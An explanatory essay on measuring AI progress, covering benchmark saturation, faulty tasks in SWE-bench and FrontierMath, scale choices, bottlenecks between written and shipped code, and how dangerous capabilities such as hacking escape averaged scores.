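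R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores is small compared with the uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 91%. The index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty as though the test had only 20 questions, the square root of 400, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. With all 400 questions, the index would be 0.007, which counts as very low saturation.

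When they made that change across their data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band (out of five), but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. Their conclusion that age predicts saturation is therefore more reliable than their estimate that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

A saturated benchmark can't show that progress has stopped. If a new model's lead over its predecessor is smaller than the margin of error, the model may not have improved, or it may have improved a lot when scores were already too close to the maximum to show it.

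### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source software projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

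At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required particular details that the description did not. For one of these tasks, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

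The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models would have been very close to it:

| | Score on all 500 tasks | Score on the other 418 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the six months | 74.9% | 89.6% |
| End of the six months | 80.9% | 96.8% |
| Increase in the odds of success | 1.4 times | 3.5 times |

On this assumption, failures on the other 418 tasks fell from about 44 to about 14, a large improvement that looked small in the published score.

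The assumption is too strict, though, because models pass some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included, from memory, a detail from the software's release notes that was missing from the task. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. The models had evidently been trained on some of the material.

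By April 2026, the best score was 93.9%, well above 83.6%, according to a co-creator of the benchmark in a Hacker News discussion of the audit, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. If OpenAI's count is right, the Anthropic model that achieved this score must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 faulty tasks. So the faults made further gains harder but did not cap scores at 83.6%.

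The co-creator called the benchmark saturated at that level and said that any model below it could still improve. But the rise from 80.9% to 93.9% is hard to interpret as a speed of progress, because some of it may come from better programming and some from better recall of published fixes or better guesses about what the hidden tests require.

Epoch AI once estimated the error rate in *SWE-bench Verified* at 5% to 10%, which it described as relatively low, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In February 2026, Epoch also improved the software through which models work on the tasks, which raised scores significantly. It retested the main models and by default displays only the new results, because a chart mixing results from both versions would show a sudden improvement that did not come from the models.

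### Faults that raise scores

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249 in a separate review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

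Some of these faults lower scores, as in SWE-bench Verified, but others raise them. If the tests check too little, an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the reviewing agents did so for 4.1%. Faulty tasks can therefore make progress look faster or slower, depending on which fault is more common and which tasks the newest models have begun to pass.

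A test can also be too lenient without being broken. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of software used in SWE-bench Verified to review code changes by AI models. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that had passed the automated tests. A rising pass rate therefore doesn't show how fast the amount of acceptable work is rising.

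### The corrections to FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its mathematics benchmark. After a fuller review by people, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the number of problems affected:

| | Corrected | Removed | Left in the new version |
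|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch therefore corrected or removed 147 (42%) of the original 350 problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's posts on the subject, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

This makes sense if the errors cost all the strong models roughly the same number of points. When two models both find the right answer to a problem, a wrong answer in the key gives neither an advantage. But it leaves both less room to improve, and this affects the trend more as models approach the limit. If the old marking had rejected every correct answer to the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, no model could have scored above 62% by solving the problems correctly, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% would have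 been impossible. This is an extreme case, because not every error would have caused correct answers to be rejected.

In a small test, correcting a single problem can noticeably change scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had each missed credit for a correct answer because of a grading fault in one problem. The set had about 50 problems, so each was worth roughly two percentage points. A trend line that joins scores from before and after such corrections will partly reflect improvements to the test.

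### Equal steps on a scale

Plotting uncapped scores on an open-ended scale can avoid all these ceilings, but equal steps on that scale may not represent equal improvements in ability.

If a system scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years, its progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which looks like acceleration, while taking square roots gives about 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0, which looks like a slowdown. All three versions rank the years in the same order, so the ranking can't show which version is right. This problem didn't arise in the five-domain example because a gain of 0.2 was assumed to always represent the same improvement.

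Lizka argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) that most benchmarks have no such fixed unit. Designers choose which tasks to include, and if they include many of similar difficulty, a small improvement will produce a large rise in the score. If a model suddenly solves 60 more FrontierMath problems, its mathematical ability may have improved generally, or it may have learned one technique that works on 60 similar problems.

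Lizka thinks such scores can help rank models and track milestones, but that people shouldn't extrapolate their trends or use them to say how far away AGI is. Lizka is more favourable to measures with natural units, such as how much money an AI agent earns or how long a task takes people.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, is doubtful even about those. METR's estimate of the time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's whole horizon, so if minutes measured ability directly, this one update would have added more ability than all earlier AI research combined. Counted in doublings, however, the update added 1.3, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

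Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. In that case, a steady gain in AI ability would produce an exponentially growing time horizon, and the curve would partly reflect how human working time increases with difficulty. Lewis accepts that the data also fit another interpretation, in which time could be the right unit and steady gains in test scores conceal exponential growth in ability.

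The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar problem, because the distances between its scores depend on the assumption that results on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the results equally well. Switching all the benchmarks to the same alternative curve would probably change the broad trend only a little, but letting the curve's shape vary between benchmarks would remove the basis for comparing distances.

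### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ceilings matter for the widely discussed finding that AI progress sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the leading score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* took the logarithm of the time horizon before checking whether progress had changed speed. Growth at a constant percentage rate is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but it would appear to accelerate continually if plotted in minutes. Using the logarithm is therefore a stricter test for acceleration.

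Both changes came at about the time reasoning models appeared, which Epoch considers a likely part of the explanation. Lewis suggests that part of the acceleration could also come from a change in the tests. Developers released many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards, mainly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones on average, and the index may not fully correct for this.

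The time horizon may have a similar weakness. METR combined very short tasks with longer ones, which seem to separate models more sharply. The trend steepens at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the long ones. If the two measures share this weakness, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, and it doesn't show that the acceleration wasn't real. New models and new tests arrived together, so it's hard to tell from these trends how much each contributed. One way to check would be to give the old and new models the same tasks, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for either group.

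### The pace in 2025 and 2026

Different measures give very different impressions of the recent pace:

| Measure | Period | Change in the best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Six months to February 2026 | 74.9% to 80.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | Eight months | 23.3% to 80.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | One year | Up 30 percentage points |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | August 2025 to February 2026 | 150.0 to 156.2 |

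The figure for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, comes from Stanford HAI, which concludes that AI capability is advancing faster than the benchmarks designed to measure it.

The audit indicates that the best models had few sound tasks left to solve in SWE-bench Verified, so its scores alone don't reliably show that progress in programming had nearly stopped. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro are evidence that models now pass many tasks they failed eight months earlier. The score rose by a factor of about three and a half, but this doesn't show that models became three and a half times as good at programming.

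The different starting points don't fully explain the contrast between the two programming tests. The odds of success rose about 13-fold on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 1.4-fold on SWE-bench Verified, or 3.5-fold without the 82 faulty tasks. The remaining difference may come from differences in the tasks, lenient tests in SWE-Bench Pro, or memorised answers. The published scores don't show how much each contributed.

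The index doesn't show a similar slowdown. According to Epoch AI's figures, the leading score rose by 4.8 points between December 2024 and June 2025, 7.6 in the next six months and 7.4 in the six months after that. The first gain was smaller, but the index's margins of error are too wide for this to be good evidence of an acceleration. If Epoch's assumed curve is about right, the figures support the claim that leading models kept improving at a roughly steady pace on the benchmarks it uses. They don't establish that general intelligence grew by the same amount every six months.

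Ceilings in individual benchmarks can also affect the index. With a slope of 1, a score of 80.9% places a model 1.4 units above a benchmark's difficulty, while the corresponding 96.8% on the 418 other SWE-bench Verified tasks would place it 3.4 units above. Results from other benchmarks reduce this error, but they can't remove it if many of them have similar faults.

Some statements about speed don't depend on how a scale is spaced. In the five-domain example, one more domain reaches human level each year, which would still be true if someone squared every score. Evaluators could therefore publish the date a system first reached human level in each domain, or first completed a particular task. They would still have to choose the milestones carefully, because ten easy ones followed by a very hard one would also make steady progress look like a slowdown.

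## Whether superhuman strengths make up for weaknesses in practice

Capping scores understates what a system can do if a great strength can make up for a missing ability, but an uncapped mean overstates it if the weakest part limits the whole. Evidence from actual work can help decide between the two.

### A job with two steps

Suppose a job has two steps, writing a program and checking it, and each takes a person an hour. The table shows how long the job takes a system that works at different speeds, where 1 is the speed of a person:

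| Speed at writing | Speed at checking | Total time | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 120 minutes | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 66 minutes | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 60.6 minutes | 1.98 |
| 10 | 2 | 36 minutes | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 126 minutes | 0.95 |

If a job takes an hour of writing and an hour of checking, speeding up only the writing can never make the whole job twice as fast. Going from 10 times the original writing speed to 100 times saves another 5.4 minutes, while doubling the speed of checking saves 30 minutes.

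The system in the last row is far better than a person at one step but half as fast at the other, checking. It does the whole job at 0.95 times a person's speed. Its capped mean speed of 0.75 slightly understates this, and its uncapped mean of 5.25 overstates it more than fivefold. If a person did the checking, the job would take 66 minutes, so the system would be very useful to someone who could take over that step.

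These results depend on how much of the total time each step takes. If writing took 90% of the time, a tenfold gain there would make the whole job 5.3 times faster. The example also assumes that the amount of checking stays the same, but a system that writes quickly may write more, which would leave more to check.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists describe the same problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can replace less of another. When σ is below 1, inputs are poor substitutes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the economy on this assumption. In its simplest form, total output is:

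output = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Each Y is the output of one task. Apart from its scale, this is a power mean with p = (σ−1)/σ, so a low σ means a low p. If every task but one had infinite output, the total would equal the output of the remaining task, which Jones and Tonetti call a "weak link".

The model makes three other important assumptions. The set of tasks never changes, although people invent new ways of doing them, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and then a tractor. Within each task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Once machines take over a task, it never returns to people.

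In the model, therefore, a surplus on one task does little to make up for a shortfall on another, but any method of doing the second task is as good as the original one. By this reasoning, an AI assistant that forgets a client's instructions can't compensate by solving more equations, but it could perhaps do so by looking the instructions up in a file.

Jones and Tonetti also used the model to study past growth. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if existing machines had kept improving at the same rate. Extending machines to more tasks mattered much more than improving them at tasks they already did.

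That result depends partly on the assumption that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Jones and Tonetti also used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic". They describe their numbers as preliminary.

Their forecasts depend heavily on the pace of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, compared with roughly 2% over the past 150 years. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060, though this is not a literal prediction. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

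Other economists expect weak links to matter less. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automating most tasks could raise output greatly even if people still do some of them. Extending the two-step job to ten steps of equal length supports this view. If nine steps became instantaneous, the job would be ten times faster, even though the remaining step had not improved.

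A weakness limits what a system can achieve, but that limit can be far above the present level. A system with one weakness might transform a job in which that weakness affects 10% of the work, but barely change one in which it affects half.

### From written code to released software

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has become very good at writing code and developers leave a record of each later stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

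They looked at three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. The next tools, interactive agents, edit files while the developer supervises, and autonomous agents complete whole assignments alone. The table shows estimated output after a developer adopts all three, where 1 is the level before adoption:

| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
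| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human effort that later stages still require, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release.

They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which corresponds to p = −3. Their formula for how much of a gain passes to the next stage is:

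gain at the next stage = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

A is the gain at the earlier stage, and θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on it. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code would raise output at the next stage by 21%, and an infinite amount would raise it by 26%. This limit is tighter than in the two-step job because the formula holds human effort at each stage fixed. In the two-step job, the person can use the time saved on writing to do more checking.

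An exponent of −3 would penalise weak areas more heavily than any value in the range Fourati averaged over, which was −1 to 1. But it describes how code combines with human effort, not how reasoning combines with memory inside a model, so it doesn't settle which exponent a composite score should use.

There are other possible reasons for the shrinking gains. AI tools may write longer code than a person would for the same purpose, which would inflate the first row of the table. Releases take time to prepare, and Demirer and colleagues measured the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, so some releases may have come too late to be counted. Each release might also contain more new features than before, which a count of releases would miss.

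The totals come from adding separate estimates for each generation of tools, so they don't describe one group of developers who gained 180%. The release figure includes nothing for autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Among the interactive agents, Claude Code raised releases by 29%, while the estimates for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero and uncertain.

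The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps because they were about to start a busy period. To check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. The corresponding rise for interactive agents was 109%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of that rise.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where finding customers isn't a problem.

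Together, the results are good evidence that a large gain in one part of a job can produce a much smaller gain in finished work. They are weaker evidence about any particular weakness of AI systems, since some teams may keep people in charge of reviews because a model makes mistakes, and others because somebody has to take responsibility for the release.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

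A company can also try to remove a bottleneck. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests (those accepted into the company's code) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

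Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI probably wasn't responsible for the whole increase. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods estimated the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

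The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company had partly replaced its slow step with faster automated reviews, as the model by Jones and Tonetti allows. The substitution succeeded if these reviews caught as many problems as people did, in which case the company removed much of its bottleneck. If they caught fewer, it raised its output partly by lowering its standards.

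There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of merged changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues had no data on defects that users found or on how hard the code would be to maintain, and they did not measure the value of the added code.

Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, with no spending limit on AI tools. Spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months. The gain from adopting AI was about 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. The researchers therefore regard their estimates as an upper limit for the industry, not an average.

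### Substitutes for memory

AI systems use similar substitutes for abilities they lack. A model without lasting memory can reread its notes or keep earlier work in its context window (the text it can take into account at once), and one that misremembers facts can search for them.

Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They accept that programmers benefit from loading an entire codebase into a model's context window, but object that this is costly, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a job requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. People who mistake the workaround for memory may therefore expect AGI too soon.

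Suppose an assistant adds 20,000 words of notes each working day and rereads all of them every evening. After 20 days it has written 400,000 words and read 4.2 million. Doubling the length of the job would roughly quadruple the reading. Summaries would reduce the reading, but the assistant would have to guess which details it will need later.

Hendrycks and colleagues separately argue that searching for facts compensates for a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training, and hides its lack of a memory for its own experiences, such as what a user said last week and why a plan changed. A system can search documents about a user, but somebody or something has to decide what to record in them.

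Later systems give this view mixed support. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher when its harness preserved its past reasoning. The model did finish the games, so calling that result an illusion would be misleading. Good notes and a long context window can evidently make up for much of the missing memory when a job fits into one session.

Those games don't test the claim about days and weeks, though, and METR's current tasks are too short to test it. A direct test would be to give systems related jobs lasting a day, a week and a month, and compare those that rely on notes with those that keep learning. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the systems with notes should fall further behind as the jobs get longer.

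The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested still invented claims despite searching trusted databases. Search can help with unreliable recall but does not eliminate the problem, though newer tools may do better.

The AGI Score's memory tests don't allow aids such as notes and tools, which is reasonable for finding out whether a model has a memory of its own. Someone deciding whether to use an AI system for a two-hour job should test it with the notes and tools it will have on that job.

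### Weaknesses that people can predict

A person can also supply the missing ability, but only after finding out where the system is weak. Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system with predictable failures is easier to use than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably.

Suppose a company has 100 tasks that each take a person an hour, and a system that can attempt all of them in almost no time. Checking a result takes half an hour, and a person has to redo every failed task:

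| System | Successes | Human work | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails unpredictably | 90 of 100 | 50 hours of checking, 10 of redoing | 1.7 |
| Fails only on a known type of task | 80 of 100 | 20 hours doing those tasks | 5.0 |

The second system has the lower score but saves 80 hours of work, compared with 40 for the first. The company can give its 20 difficult tasks to people from the start and doesn't have to check the others. If the first system improved to 99 successes, people would still have to spend 51 hours checking and redoing its work, unless the company accepted one mistake in 100.

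No average of success rates, capped or uncapped, reflects this difference. An uneven profile can be fairly easy to manage if its gaps match types of work that people recognise. Prunty and colleagues warn that people's intuitions about where AI will fail are unreliable because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. For example, people usually expect someone who can prove a difficult theorem to be able to read a clock.

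### Strengths that are dangerous on their own

A weakness that makes a system less useful doesn't necessarily make it less dangerous. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Running a bank requires many things to go right, while an attacker may need to break only one of them. The paper gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

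Suppose an organisation has 20 separate computer systems, and an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into each. The chance of getting into at least one is 18%. If AI raises the chance for each system to 5%, the overall chance rises to 64%. This result holds even if the AI is very bad at remembering conversations or understanding pictures.

Weaknesses can also limit attackers. Breaking into a network may achieve little if they can't find the valuable data or avoid detection, so a system that lacked those skills would be less dangerous on its own. But a criminal who already has them may need help only with the break-in. A risk assessment therefore has to consider what people could do with the system as well as what it could do alone.

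A capped composite score is a poor warning signal for dangers such as hacking. Improvements in hacking beyond human level don't raise the score. Below that level, even a large improvement has only a small effect on an average over many domains, and a decline elsewhere can cancel it out. The AGI Score doesn't include hacking as a domain.

Removing the cap would help only a little. An uncapped total would rise whether a system became much better at hacking or at chess, so someone watching for danger would have to look at the separate results to find out which had happened.

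By 2026, leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, used separate thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In general, a developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches the threshold in any one area. This is more like taking the highest score than averaging the scores, because poor performance in biology doesn't offset a dangerous level of skill in hacking.

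Thresholds, like other pass marks, don't show how far a model is above or below them. Separate thresholds can also miss a danger that comes from combining abilities. A system that is only moderately good at hacking and at persuasion might still be able to trick an employee into revealing a password and then use it to steal data. Evaluators would have to test the whole attack to find out.
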